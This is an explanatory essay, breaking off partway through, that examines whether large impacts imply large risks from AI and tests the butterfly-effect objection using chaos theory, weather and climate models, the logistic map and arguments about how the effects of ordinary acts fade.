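# The butterfly-effect objection to inferring large risks from large impacts

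## What is the argument from large impacts, and what is the objection to it?

The argument from large impacts infers that a development is likely to carry large risks because its impacts will be large. Unlike most arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could end in disaster, it doesn't describe how the disaster would happen. Other arguments suggest, for example, that AI systems might come to pursue goals that clash with human ones, or help somebody build a weapon. The objection to the argument from large impacts starts from the butterfly effect, the popular name for sensitive dependence, in which a tiny change in the present state of a system leads to a very different later state. The objector asks why, if small actions also have enormous consequences in the long run, the same inference does not imply that they are dangerous too.

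The argument and the objection appear together in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which Katja Grace and Nathan Young published in August 2024. (AI Impacts is a research group that studies what AI is likely to do to the world.) Grace and Young boil each argument down to a few numbered claims and put selected counterarguments underneath. The entry on large impacts has two claims:

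1. Measured against the scale of human society, the impacts of AI development will be very large.
2. "Large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks"

They leave the reader to conclude that AI development raises the chance of large risks. The wiki version, AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, is about risks as large as human extinction or a drastic loss of human influence over the long-run future. That page comes closest to defending the second claim in a caption to a photograph of replicas of Columbus's ships, which says that events with large consequences for many aspects of life are arguably more likely to have catastrophic ones. The crossing was certainly a catastrophe for the people already living in the Americas, but one example picked with hindsight does not establish a general tendency.

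One counterargument is that "large" is too vague to test, since the continued production of electricity also has large impacts. The other is the butterfly-effect objection. Grace and Young write that minor changes frequently have large impacts on the world, and that by this reasoning "perhaps we should never leave the house".

Grace and Young say in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (September 2024) that they considered large impacts one of the worst arguments they tested. The piece reports four quick polls of the American public. Each participant gave a probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and then gave a probability again. The arguments Grace and Young had considered worst were also roughly the worst at changing participants' probabilities. The public therefore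 seemed to agree with them, but the poll is weak evidence of this because a control text, which argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, ranked third for how compelling people found it. The 500 people in the main round saw no counterarguments, so their answers are not evidence for or against the butterfly-effect objection.

The argument is still worth examining because it relies on so few assumptions. Someone with no opinion about how future AI systems will work, or who will control them, could accept both claims.

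### From influence to danger

Richard Ngo named the "argument from large impacts" in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), where he set out six arguments for working on AI safety without necessarily endorsing them. It comes last in his list, which runs roughly from most specific to most general. The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as broadly capable as a person. Ngo wrote that even someone very uncertain about how AGI will arrive should think it likely to have a very large impact, so research into how to direct that impact could be very valuable. In his weak version, AGI is at least as big an economic jump as the industrial revolution and therefore affects the long-term future. In his strong version, AGI makes humans the second most intelligent species on the planet, and the more intelligent one ends up in control unless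 somebody finds a reliable way to prevent it. The strong version does suggest danger, but the danger comes from AGI's superior intelligence rather than the size of its impact, and AI Impacts lists it as a separate argument.

For the weak version, Ngo referred readers to Ben Garfinkel's talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), given at an effective altruism conference. Garfinkel set out an intuitive case that working on AI is a good way to have leverage over the future. Its premises are that the future matters most, that technology will probably make it very different from the present, and that AI stands out among the technologies likely to make especially large changes. Garfinkel largely accepted the premises but denied that the conclusion follows. He pointed out that an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well could probably have done very little with a lasting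 and foreseeable effect on the world today. Leverage requires an outcome that is not yet settled, that will last once it is settled, and that is foreseeably good or bad. Ngo replied that AI will probably arrive faster than industry did and concentrate power more during the transition, which should make its long-term effects easier to influence.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (September 2021; "x-risk" is short for existential risk) has five steps. Advanced AI is likely to have a large impact relative to other developments, so it is more likely than they are to affect humanity's long-term trajectory. Other things equal, developments with large impacts are more likely to be worth influencing. Some developments may be harder to influence than others, but AI looks tractable. So AI is especially likely to be worth trying to influence. Despite the title, none of the five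 steps is about danger. The 2024 list links to this page as the full treatment of the two-step argument, but the page argues for a different conclusion.

The two conclusions are independent, since a development can be worth influencing without being dangerous, and the reverse. If its possible results ranged from good to wonderful, it would be well worth steering and would threaten nobody. An asteroid that no one could deflect would be a grave risk, but trying to influence it would be futile. Inferring danger from large impacts requires a reason to expect that some of those impacts will be terrible, and neither Garfinkel's premises nor the five steps supply one. Grace and Young name Ngo as the one person who has discussed their two-step argument favourably, and according to a note, Young thinks it 80% likely that Ngo endorsed it at the time. That estimate seems high, given that Ngo's weak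 version reaches a different conclusion.

The change of conclusion also opens the argument to the butterfly-effect objection. Suppose that going out for milk today decides who wins an election in two hundred years. Nobody could use that fact to get a better winner, because nobody can tell which candidate the trip will help. Garfinkel's requirement that effects be foreseeable and the tractability step on the 2021 page both exclude the trip for milk. The two-step argument doesn't exclude it, because it requires only that the impact be large.

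### Four terms, and one trip to the airport

We need some terms to state the objection exactly. Suppose a traveller will miss a flight if the trip to the airport takes more than 50 minutes. The train takes 35, 40 or 45 minutes, each equally likely. The car takes 25 minutes on a clear road and 55 in traffic, also equally likely.

The *outcome distribution* of an action is its possible outcomes together with their probabilities, as judged before acting. For the train it is three durations with a probability of one third each, and for the car it is two durations with a probability of one half each. Both average 40 minutes. They differ in *spread*, which is how widely a distribution ranges around its average. The usual measure is the variance, the average of the squared distances from the mean:

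- train: (5² + 0² + 5²) / 3 ≈ 17
- car: (15² + 15²) / 2 = 225

A *catastrophe* is an outcome worse than a stated threshold. For the traveller, it means missing the flight, which has probability zero by train and one half by car. In the debate about AI, it means human extinction or an irrecoverable collapse.

The *counterfactual difference* is the gap between what happens if somebody takes an action and what would have happened otherwise. If the traveller drives and arrives in 25 minutes, on a day when the train would have taken 45, the counterfactual difference is 20 minutes. It compares two ways that particular day could go, only one of which happens. The traveller can work out the distributions of travel times before leaving home but cannot know this difference.

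In practice, people dispute which alternative to compare against when measuring an impact. The 2021 AI Impacts page raises this as a difficulty for its own argument. The impact of AI could mean the difference between a future with AI and either a future with no AI at all or a world that stays roughly as it is now forever. Both alternatives are highly unlikely, and it is not obvious why the difference from either should matter.

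The word "risk" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes five common senses, including an unwanted event that may or may not occur, the probability of such an event, and its probability multiplied by its severity. "The chance of large risks" makes sense only if a risk is an event, so the second claim of the two-step argument is that large impacts generally raise the probability of a catastrophe. Financial economists also use variance as a measure of riskiness, and in that sense a wide distribution is a large risk by definition. That would make the second claim easier to defend, but a wide distribution need not include extinction among its possible outcomes.

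The claim is also easy to confuse with a principle from *Big bang, low bar* (2023), that the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar should be for taking a risk seriously. This principle is about how much evidence to require once a possible harm has been identified. It does not imply that big things are more likely to do harm, which is a premise of the large-impacts argument.

### The objection step by step

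The remark about never leaving the house is a *reductio ad absurdum*, a refutation that draws an untenable consequence from whatever it is meant to refute. The target need not be a single statement. As Nicholas Rescher explains in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductio ad Absurdum*, it can also be a mode of reasoning or a rule of procedure. Here it is a mode of reasoning, and in full the objection runs:

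1. Whatever has large impacts raises the probability of a catastrophe.
2. Every action has large impacts, however trivial it looks.
3. So every action raises the probability of a catastrophe.
4. But (3) is absurd.
5. So (1) or (2) is false.

The objector takes (2) from the butterfly effect and therefore gives up (1). Without (1), nothing connects the large impacts of AI with catastrophe.

One reason to call (3) absurd is practical. If every action makes catastrophe more likely, we ought to do nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a close parallel. If my right not to be killed by you covered everything you do that raises my chance of death at all, you could not drive a car in my town, and human society would be impossible. But in both cases the absurdity depends on an extra rule that nobody may raise the probability even slightly. Someone who rejects that rule could accept (3)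 and still go out.

The other answer needs no extra rule. To raise a probability is to raise it compared with some alternative. Staying in is also something a person does, and the butterfly effect applies to it just as much. If those are the only two options, (3) implies both of these:

- P(catastrophe | go out) > P(catastrophe | stay in)
- P(catastrophe | stay in) > P(catastrophe | go out)

The two claims cannot both be true. Rescher separates the strictest reductios, which end in a self-contradiction, from looser ones that end in a falsehood or merely in something implausible. The quip about the house is the strictest kind when read comparatively, although it sounds like the loosest.

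Even a strict reductio shows only that the premises cannot all be true as written. Rescher describes a will that leaves a man's sister any three of his valuables and his daughter the rest. The sister picks the house and two pieces of jewellery. Rescher expects a court to refuse her, because on the same reading she could have taken the house, the bank account and the family business and left the daughter almost nothing. The court would reject the unrestricted reading but keep the will. A defender of the large-impacts argument can likewise look for a restricted reading of its premises, starting with (1).

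Grace and Young wrote that large impacts *generally* raise the chance of large risks, which allows for some exceptions. But small actions vastly outnumber developments like AI, so if (2) is true and small actions are harmless, nearly everything with large impacts is an exception. Anyone who defends the argument this way has to say what kind of large impact the generalisation covers, and why AI has that kind of impact.

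One could also deny (2). Some disturbances grow and others die away, and which of these happens to the effects of a trip to the shops is a factual question. Grace and Young say only that minor changes "frequently" have large impacts, which is weaker than (2). The objection still applies to this weaker claim, because if (1) held and even a fair share of ordinary errands had consequences on the scale of human society, those errands would raise the probability of catastrophe, which is hard to believe.

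Or the defender can accept both premises but argue that "large impacts" means something different in each. An argument equivocates when it uses a term in two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that death is the end of life, happiness is the end of life, and so death is happiness, where "end" first means the point at which life stops and then means its purpose. In (2), "large impacts" seems to mean a large counterfactual difference, i.e. that the world in two hundred years would be very different if the traveller had taken the train. In (1), it may mean something about the outcome distribution, for instance that the action makes extreme results more likely. If so, both premises could be true and (3) would still not follow.

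But the defender also needs "large impacts" to have a single meaning. The phrase occurs in both claims of the two-step argument, and the inference to danger is valid only if AI has large impacts in the same sense in which large impacts raise the probability of catastrophe. Grace and Young say that the impacts are large "relative to the scale of human society", but that description leaves open whether to measure them by a counterfactual difference or by a change in the outcome distribution.

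## Do small actions really have large consequences?

The objection takes its claim that trivial actions have large impacts from meteorology. In 1961 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reran part of a weather simulation using values from an old printout. The simulated weather looked nothing like the first run because he had typed the rounded value .506 instead of the original .506127, as Campbell recounts in *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon* (2025).

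The two values differ by about one part in 4,000. Lorenz later recalled that the gap between the runs doubled roughly every four days, and that by some point in the second month the runs had nothing in common. Growth of this kind is exponential. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, write it as

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

where δ₀ is the size of the initial disturbance, δ(t) is its size at time t, and λ is the growth rate, known as the Lyapunov exponent. In a chaotic system λ is positive. Rearranging the formula gives the time T that a disturbance takes to reach some size Δ that matters:

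T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Lorenz's rounding error was 0.000127. It doubled every four days, so it would take about 13 doublings, or 52 days, to grow to 1, which is larger than the original value. This agrees with his recollection. Rounding a thousand times more finely would have added only ten doublings, or 40 days of forecast.

Better measurements therefore let a forecaster predict only slightly further ahead. T is finite for every δ₀ above zero, which is the important point for the objector. In a system that obeys the formula, every disturbance eventually matters, although smaller ones take somewhat longer.

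### How soon the weather changes

In 1963 Lorenz published a model with three equations, which became the standard example of chaos. He couldn't use it to work out how soon forecasts of the real atmosphere must fail. According to Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*, he wrote at the time that the limit could conceivably be "a few days or a few centuries". The equations leave out how motions of different sizes affect one another. In the atmosphere, a low-pressure system a thousand kilometres across contains clouds, which contain eddies, which contain smaller eddies. Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in the smaller motions grow faster and then spread to the larger ones.

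Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, shows why this puts a ceiling on forecasts. Suppose that forecasters have perfect observations and a model that divides the atmosphere into boxes 10 km wide. Their forecasts are good for seven days, and the only source of error is that the model treats the air inside each box as uniform. They buy a bigger computer and halve the boxes. But errors at the new smallest scale grow twice as fast, so they gain only three and a half days. The next halving gains half as much again:

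7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Palmer calls this the "real butterfly effect". In the 1963 model, forecasters can predict as far ahead as they like if they make the initial error small enough. In the system Lorenz described in 1969, they cannot predict beyond a fixed horizon unless the initial error is exactly zero.

The factor of one half is only an illustration. In the standard theory of turbulence, which Valadão and colleagues use, the time an eddy takes to turn over is proportional to the two-thirds power of its size, so each halving of size multiplies the time by about 0.63. The series then adds up to 2.7 times its first term instead of 2, so a first term of seven days gives a total of 19 days. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) puts published estimates for the atmosphere between 7 and about 14 days, while Lorenz's 1969 estimate was closer to three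 weeks.

The evidence for this horizon comes largely from models. Palmer describes an experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig compared pairs of forecasts with slightly different starting points, then repeated the comparison with starting differences a thousand times smaller. In physics-based models the tiny differences grew very quickly, as Lorenz's argument predicts. An AI forecasting model did not reproduce this growth, perhaps because small-scale errors in its training data were already about as large as they could get. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the equations of fluid motion strictly imply a finite horizon. The two-week horizon is an average, and on some days the atmosphere is predictable for longer.

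If Lorenz was right, a trip to the shops should alter the details of the weather within weeks.

### Is any disturbance too small?

Roger Pielke Sr, an emeritus professor of atmospheric science, told Campbell that a butterfly's flap cannot lead to a tornado thousands of kilometres away under any circumstances. Bo-Wen Shen, a mathematician who has written a lot about the subject, told her that the idea is a metaphor that nobody has proved or disproved. Lorenz said shortly before his death in 2008 that he didn't really know whether a flap could have this effect.

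The main physical reason for doubt is viscosity, the internal friction that turns very small motions of air into heat. Valadão and colleagues tested this in a shell model, a simplified set of equations that tracks turbulent motion by size but not by location. They introduced a disturbance at a size where friction dominates and averaged the results of 1,000 runs. The disturbance first shrank, in some cases by several orders of magnitude, and then grew exponentially. They conclude that the literal butterfly effect is "theoretically possible", but that the disturbance may first shrink until it is indistinguishable from thermal noise, the random jostling of molecules.

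A person walking stirs the air on a scale of about a metre, which is much larger than the motions that friction erases. For a wind of 10 metres per second and a length of a kilometre or more, Valadão and colleagues give a Reynolds number (the ratio of inertia to friction in a flow) of at least about a billion. For a length of one kilometre and a Reynolds number of a billion, their formula for the size of the smallest eddies, L₀Re^(−3/4), gives about 0.2 millimetres. In *The real butterfly effect*, Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) judged that the effect does exist for disturbances that are small compared with weather systems but large compared with the motions that friction controls. They also called the effect intermittent, so it need not be equally strong every day. The disturbances made by walkers and cars are in the range they describe.

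A calculation by the physicist Michael Berry, retold in *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy* (Palmer, 2024), suggests that even much smaller disturbances survive. It treats air molecules as hard spheres with a radius R of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, which travel a distance l of 10⁻⁷ metres between collisions. A small error in a molecule's direction changes where it hits the next molecule, and this multiplies the error by about l/R, which is 1,000. If a butterfly in the Andromeda galaxy, 10²² metres away, moves a wing weighing 10⁻⁵ kilograms by one centimetre, the change in the wing's gravitational pull alters the direction of a molecule on Earth by about 10⁻⁹⁰ radians. Thirty collisions, which take 30 nanoseconds, multiply that by 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, so the molecule ends up going in a completely different direction. The gravitational pull of a single electron at the edge of the visible universe would have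 the same effect after about 50 collisions.

Palmer adds that the weather changes within a couple of weeks. This step is less secure than the arithmetic, because it relies on errors in the atmosphere spreading from small scales to large ones, as Lorenz supposed. The shell model gives it some support. When Valadão and colleagues started two copies of the model in the same state and gave them different thermal noise, the difference between the copies grew until it reached the large scales. So a flap whose motion fades into the thermal noise may still change the weather some weeks later, if it alters how the molecules move and therefore the noise itself, though no forecaster could trace the change back to the flap.

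### Who is born

Sometimes the weather affects history directly. On 8 November 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall earlier than planned, because fog had ruled out a flight to Berlin and he had to catch a train. Thirteen minutes later a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking. Nobody could have forecast the fog months earlier, but if the physics above is right, almost any errand in July could have determined whether it formed that night.

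More generally, small actions can have large consequences by changing who is conceived. Each child comes from one egg and one of many millions of sperm, so a couple who conceive slightly later will almost certainly have a different child. Derek Parfit made this fact famous among philosophers in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he argued that policies meant to benefit future people also change who those people will be.

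Ordinary errands do the same, and we can make a rough estimate of how quickly. About 130 million babies are born each year in a world of 8 billion people, so on any given day about one person in 11,000 fathers or conceives a child who is later born. Suppose a driver holds up a hundred strangers for a few seconds, slightly shifting the timing of everything they do that day. The chance that one of them has a different child as a result is about 1%. After eleven weeks of daily driving, it is about 50%. This estimate leaves out the other people whom those strangers go on to delay. The different children grow up and marry people who would otherwise have married somebody else, and within a few generations there may be hardly anyone alive who would have existed otherwise. A change in the weather would speed this up, since it affects the timing of millions of people at once.

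### Does it matter who they are?

Different people might still build much the same society, but close elections suggest that small things can at least decide who governs. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. One county's confusing "butterfly ballot" led more than 2,000 supporters of Al Gore to vote for another candidate by mistake, according to political scientists who studied it. A different ballot design would not have changed the result in 1984, when Walter Mondale lost 49 of the 50 states to Ronald Reagan. But a small change made much earlier, such as in 1900, might have meant that neither man was ever born.

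A leader's effect is harder to measure because countries do not usually replace their leaders at random. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken 2009) addresses this problem by studying assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. It focuses on 251 serious attempts, meaning those in which the attacker used the weapon, of which 59 killed the leader. Once the weapon has been used, success is largely a matter of luck, so the countries whose leaders survived show roughly what would have happened in the others. A transition to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was killed than after a failed attempt, and the effects on institutions lasted at least ten years. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect.

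This is unusually good evidence that tiny accidents can change a country's institutions. It doesn't show whether the change lasts for centuries, and the result for democracies suggests that some institutions are largely unaffected by the loss of a leader.

Two officers may each have prevented a nuclear war. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped signalling charges around the Soviet submarine B-59, which was carrying a nuclear torpedo. By one account, the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, talked him out of it. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. The system had in fact registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

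Neither case is as clear as the popular version. The story about the torpedo relies heavily on what one crew member recalled decades later. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm without him. Still, it would be surprising if it made no difference who was on duty, and a slightly different past would have put somebody else there.

### What small changes may leave alone

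The opposing view is that the large features of the world are much more stable than its details. Cook (2018), in *The other butterfly effect*, argues that a butterfly's flap usually has no effect. He says sensitive systems are sensitive "in particular ways under particular circumstances" and can otherwise be quite hard to shift, so a raging bull may have little more effect in the long run than a butterfly. A reader asked him for evidence, but the page contains none.

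Palmer notes that in Lorenz's 1963 model, a cluster of nearby starting points can stay together, smear out or scatter completely, depending on where it begins. The model's state moves back and forth between two regimes, and a little random noise can make each regime last longer by disrupting the transitions. But a cluster that stays together for a while may still spread apart later, and in the shell model even the disturbances that friction had damped grew in the end. If Cook means that most flaps don't change next year's daily weather, chaos theory counts against his claim. The claim is more defensible if he means that they don't change the broad pattern of the weather.

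Forecasters already rely on this difference. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has issued seasonal forecasts since 1997 and monthly ones since 2004. According to *Living with the butterfly effect*, these show that forecasters can predict more than two weeks ahead if they choose carefully which scales to predict. For example, they can predict that Dallas will be hotter in July than in January, but not whether it will rain there on a particular day next July.

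A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum considered whether small actions can affect human survival. Sempere (2022), in *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*, proposed using quantum randomness to make some important decisions. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, so deciding this way might ensure that humanity survives in at least some branches. Sempere thought that choosing the colour of your house this way would not help, because it would not affect the chance of extinction from AI, an asteroid or a pandemic in any branch.

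In the comments on the proposal, one participant called it a strong empirical claim that small random events make no difference to extinction. If someone had painted one house a different colour a thousand years ago, this participant would expect today's weather to resemble the historical average rather than the weather we actually have. Someone replied that many small differences get "rounded down to 0", as when a slightly worse exam mark never affects a decision. They added that some routes to extinction might be attractors, states towards which a system moves from many different starting points. It would then be as odd for a small event to prevent extinction by those routes as for one to have prevented the industrial revolution.

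The first participant answered with the example of particles bouncing around in a box. If you change one particle's direction very slightly, the whole arrangement will eventually be different. But this example supports both sides, because the temperature and pressure in the box stay the same. Both participants acknowledged relying on intuitions.

Another commenter pointed out that the world already contains a lot of randomness. Molecular noise affects how chromosomes exchange segments when eggs and sperm form, so many people would have a slightly different genetic makeup if the world ran again from the same state. The commenter expected society to diverge substantially within hundreds of years at most. Sempere later quoted this comment when he noted that he was less excited about the idea than before. The randomness is also a problem for the butterfly-effect objection, because if the future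 would differ even with every human action held fixed, there may be no single fact about what would have happened had the traveller stayed at home. The counterfactual difference then has no definite size, and it is hard to say how much of it the trip caused.

People in the Americas and Eurasia invented farming independently, thousands of years after they had lost contact with one another. This is close to a rerun of history, which we almost never get. The individuals were entirely different, so the invention of farming cannot have depended on a few particular people being born. Industrialisation is harder to judge, because it began in one region and spread before any other could industrialise independently. It may have been bound to happen eventually, but a delay of a few centuries would still have meant very different lives for billions of people.

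Whether small actions can cause or prevent extinction depends on the threat. A large asteroid on course to hit the Earth next century will arrive regardless of who is born before then, although small events might determine whether anyone deflects it. Nuclear war seems more sensitive to small events, if the accounts of the close calls in 1962 and 1983 are even roughly right.

The objector can therefore defend the premise that every action has large impacts if different people, leaders and weather count as large impacts. Almost any action probably has such impacts within a few centuries, and replacing nearly everyone on Earth is surely large relative to human society. Nobody has established or ruled out that a typical errand changes whether civilisation industrialises or humanity survives.

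## Does an action that changes the future make catastrophe more likely?

The main reply to the butterfly-effect objection is that an action can change which future happens without making a catastrophe more probable. This reply already appears in Lorenz's talk *Predictability* (1972), which made the butterfly famous. Before trying to answer the question in the subtitle, whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil sets off a tornado in Texas, Lorenz pointed out that if one flap can help produce a tornado, so can every other flap by that butterfly and by millions of others, and so can everything people do. He added that if a flap can help produce a tornado, it can equally well help prevent one.

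Lorenz proposed that over the years tiny disturbances "neither increase nor decrease the frequency" of events such as tornadoes, and at most change their sequence. Suppose a county has one tornado every ten years on average. A butterfly's flap might delay the next one from 2031 to 2034, but somebody deciding whether to build a storm shelter there can ignore such effects. Lorenz offered no proof of this proposal, and spent most of the talk on whether a flap can change even the sequence.

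We can call an effect *merely chaotic* if it changes which outcome occurs without changing how likely each outcome is. If the effects of going out for milk are all merely chaotic, the trip can have enormous consequences without being dangerous. This would support the defender's charge that the objection equivocates on "large impacts".

### Different outcomes, equal risks

Let X be how well the world turns out if the traveller goes out, and Y how well it turns out if the traveller stays in. Suppose that both have the same variance, s². Let ρ be the correlation between them, which is 1 if they always rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated. Then

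Var(X − Y) = s² + s² − 2ρs² = 2s²(1 − ρ)

Just after the decision, the two worlds are nearly identical, so ρ is close to 1 and the difference between their outcomes is small. As the worlds diverge through chaos, ρ falls towards 0 and the variance of the difference grows towards 2s², twice the variance of either outcome. But the probability of a catastrophe if the traveller goes out depends only on the distribution of X, and ρ can fall from 1 to 0 without changing that distribution.

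For example, let X and Y each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let a catastrophe be any outcome below −4. When ρ is 0, the average distance between X and Y is 2/√π, or about 1.13. The choice between going out and staying in therefore changes the outcome by more than one standard deviation on average. Yet the probability of catastrophe is about 1 in 32,000 whatever the traveller does.

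Lorenz's point about prevention explains how both can be true. The effect of the trip on the risk is

P(X < −4) − P(Y < −4) = P(X < −4 and Y ≥ −4) − P(Y < −4 and X ≥ −4)

The first term on the right is the probability that going out leads to a catastrophe that staying in would have avoided. The second is the probability that going out avoids a catastrophe that staying in would have led to. In this example each is about 1 in 32,000, so they cancel. People can easily imagine the first kind of case and forget the second.

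An action with a much smaller counterfactual difference can be more dangerous. Suppose a policy makes every outcome worse by exactly 0.1, so that X = Y − 0.1. This difference is less than a tenth of the trip's, but the probability of catastrophe rises by about half, from 0.0032% to 0.0048%. The size of the counterfactual difference is therefore a poor guide to the change in risk, even as a rule of thumb.

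The algebra shows only that an action can make a large difference without changing the risk. It assumes that X and Y have the same distribution, and gives no reason to expect this of a real errand. To find out whether we should expect it, we need to know how chaos affects the frequency of bad outcomes.

### Changing the state and changing the rule

The logistic map is a chaotic system simple enough to work this out by hand:

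x → rx(1 − x)

The logistic map, x → rx(1 − x), can serve as a crude model of an animal population. Here x is the population as a fraction of its maximum, r sets how fast the animals breed, and each application of the rule gives the population one generation later. With r = 4 and a starting value of 0.1, the population goes 0.1, 0.36, 0.92, 0.29, 0.82 and so on. A very crowded generation leaves few descendants. Here, a catastrophe means a crash to below 1% of the maximum.

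*Lyapunov Exponent* (Knill 2005) shows that the logistic map is chaotic at r = 4. Its Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, so small differences double each generation on average. Suppose we shift the starting population by 10⁻¹⁰, which is one animal in a maximum population of ten billion. At that rate, after 33 generations the shift has grown by a factor of 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, to nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. From then on, the populations with and without the extra animal follow completely different paths.

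To find how often each population crashes, we can follow a derivation in MathWorld, an online encyclopedia of mathematics. It replaces x with a new variable y, where x = sin²(πy/2). The rule then doubles y if y is at most ½, and otherwise replaces it with 2 − 2y. This stretches each half of the range over the whole range, so values evenly spread between 0 and 1 stay evenly spread. From almost every starting point, y also visits all parts of its range equally often in the long run. The population is below 0.01 whenever y is below (2/π) arcsin(0.1), which is about 0.064, so it crashes in 6.4% of generations. The extra animal changes which generations those are, but not the percentage.

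If the animals breed slightly more slowly, with r = 3.9, the map is still chaotic, so an extra animal still changes the whole later path. But rx(1 − x) can never exceed r/4, which is 0.975, and a population of 0.975 leads to one of 3.9 × 0.975 × 0.025, or about 0.095. Once the population has settled into its usual range, it never falls below this level. At r = 4, a crash begins when the population climbs above 99.7% of the maximum, and at r = 3.9 it can't climb that high. Reducing r by 2.5% therefore prevents the catastrophe, while adding an animal had no effect on how often it happened.

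Adding an animal changes the state of the system, while slowing the breeding changes the rule that determines how one state leads to the next. Going out for milk looks like a change of state. The distinction is less sharp outside mathematics, because a society's laws, habits and machines are part of the physical state of the world. Repealing a law is therefore a change of state too. But a law resembles a rule because it lasts and, while it does, affects the outcomes of many later disturbances.

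Some chaotic systems, unlike the logistic map at r = 4, can settle into either of two long-run patterns, like a ball on a ridge that can roll into either of two valleys. If crashes are common in one pattern and never happen in the other, a tiny push at the right moment can permanently change how often they occur. So it is not a general law that small disturbances never change frequencies. Lorenz's proposal may still be right about tornadoes, but applying it to human history requires a separate argument.

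The word "frequency" is also hard to apply to extinction, which can happen only once. If the first crash wiped out the animals for good, the extra animal could make the difference between their dying out in generation 5 and in generation 50. For the animals, that is more than a change in the order of events. But the extra animal could delay extinction as easily as hasten it, and someone who did not know the exact starting population would have no reason to expect one more than the other. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, "frequency" should therefore mean the probability that it happens in a given year, if it has not happened already.

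### One climate, simulated thirty times

Climate scientists have run a more realistic version of this experiment. In *The Community Earth System Model (CESM) Large Ensemble Project*, Kay, Deser and colleagues (2015) ran thirty simulations of the climate up to 2100, with the same model and the same greenhouse gases. They started 28 of the runs from the first run's state on 1 January 1920, changing only the air temperatures, by about 10⁻¹⁴ degrees. Deser told Snider (2016), for *40 Earths*, that this was "the proverbial butterfly effect" and that nobody could ever measure such a small change.

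The runs produced very different regional histories. *Forced and Internal Components of Winter Air Temperature Trends over North America* (Deser, Terray and Phillips, 2016) compares their winter trends from 1963 to 2012. In run 28 the northwest of the continent cooled and the southeast warmed, while in run 19 the reverse happened. Across the runs, the fifty-year trend in Fairbanks, Alaska, ranged from 1.8°C of cooling to 6.1°C of warming. So in the model, a rounding error in 1920 was enough to determine whether winters in Fairbanks got colder or much warmer over those fifty years.

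But when Deser and colleagues averaged all thirty runs, the random ups and downs largely cancelled and left the *forced* trend they shared, the model's response to outside influences such as greenhouse gases. This trend was a warming of about 0.5 to 1.5°C over most of the United States and 2 to 3°C along the Arctic border. The runs agreed even more closely on warming for the planet as a whole. Kay and colleagues found that, under a scenario with very high emissions, the planet warmed by about 5°C by 2100 in every run, and the runs differed by only about 0.4°C.

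Kay and colleagues also ran the model for more than a thousand years with outside influences fixed at their 1850 levels. Global temperature still rose or fell over twenty-year periods, by up to about 0.2°C per decade, and was equally likely to do either. In the runs with rising greenhouse gases, cooling over ten or twenty years had stopped happening by the middle of this century. The greenhouse gases resemble a change in r because they altered which trends were possible, while the rounding errors only determined which of the possible trends occurred. RealClimate's *Butterflies, tornadoes and climate modelling* (2008), written by climate scientists, similarly describes climate change as a change in the structure of the system rather than in the particular path it takes.

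It would have been hard to learn this from any single run. In run 13, winters on the East Coast of the United States cooled by about 3°C between 1979 and 2012, despite the greenhouse gases. Someone who saw only that run might have drawn the wrong conclusion about the gases' effect. We are in the same position with human history, because we observe only one path and have to work out the distribution of possible paths by other means.

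The ensemble supports Lorenz's proposal for common outcomes such as global warming, at least within the model, but it is much weaker evidence about rare ones. A catastrophe with a probability of 3% has a 40% chance of never occurring in thirty runs, so a tiny disturbance could double or halve such a risk without anyone noticing. All thirty runs also started from essentially the same ocean, so, as Kay and colleagues point out, they leave out the natural variability that comes from different ocean states.

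### Do the effects of an ordinary act fade away?

We don't have many runs of human history to compare, but Shiller (2021), in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, argues on general grounds that ordinary acts barely alter the probabilities of anything we care about in the far future. He is responding to a story by the philosopher James Lenman, set around 100 BC in what is now southern Germany. A bandit called Richard destroys a village but spares a pregnant woman, Angie. She is an ancestor of Hitler, who would never have existed if Richard had killed her.

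Shiller answers that sparing Angie may have made Hitler's birth possible without making a dictator like him any more likely in the twentieth century. If you put the three of diamonds on top of a deck and then shuffle fairly, it is no more likely than any other card to end up on top. Two thousand years of accidents could shuffle the possibilities in the same way.

Shiller defines a *probability shift* as half the sum of the absolute changes in the probability of each possibility. For instance, a way of tossing a coin that gives heads 60% of the time has a shift of 0.1 compared with a fair toss. Buying a certain brand of cereal would have massive effects if it produced a shift of 0.02 between "genocide in the next century" and "no genocide in the next century", but not if the shift were 10⁻²⁰.

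His argument that ordinary acts produce only tiny shifts has three premises:

1. A large random sample usually resembles the population it comes from.
2. The futures that an ordinary act leaves open are like a random sample of all the futures that were open before.
3. If chance events are everywhere, this sample is enormous compared with the number of kinds of future that differ in ways we care about.

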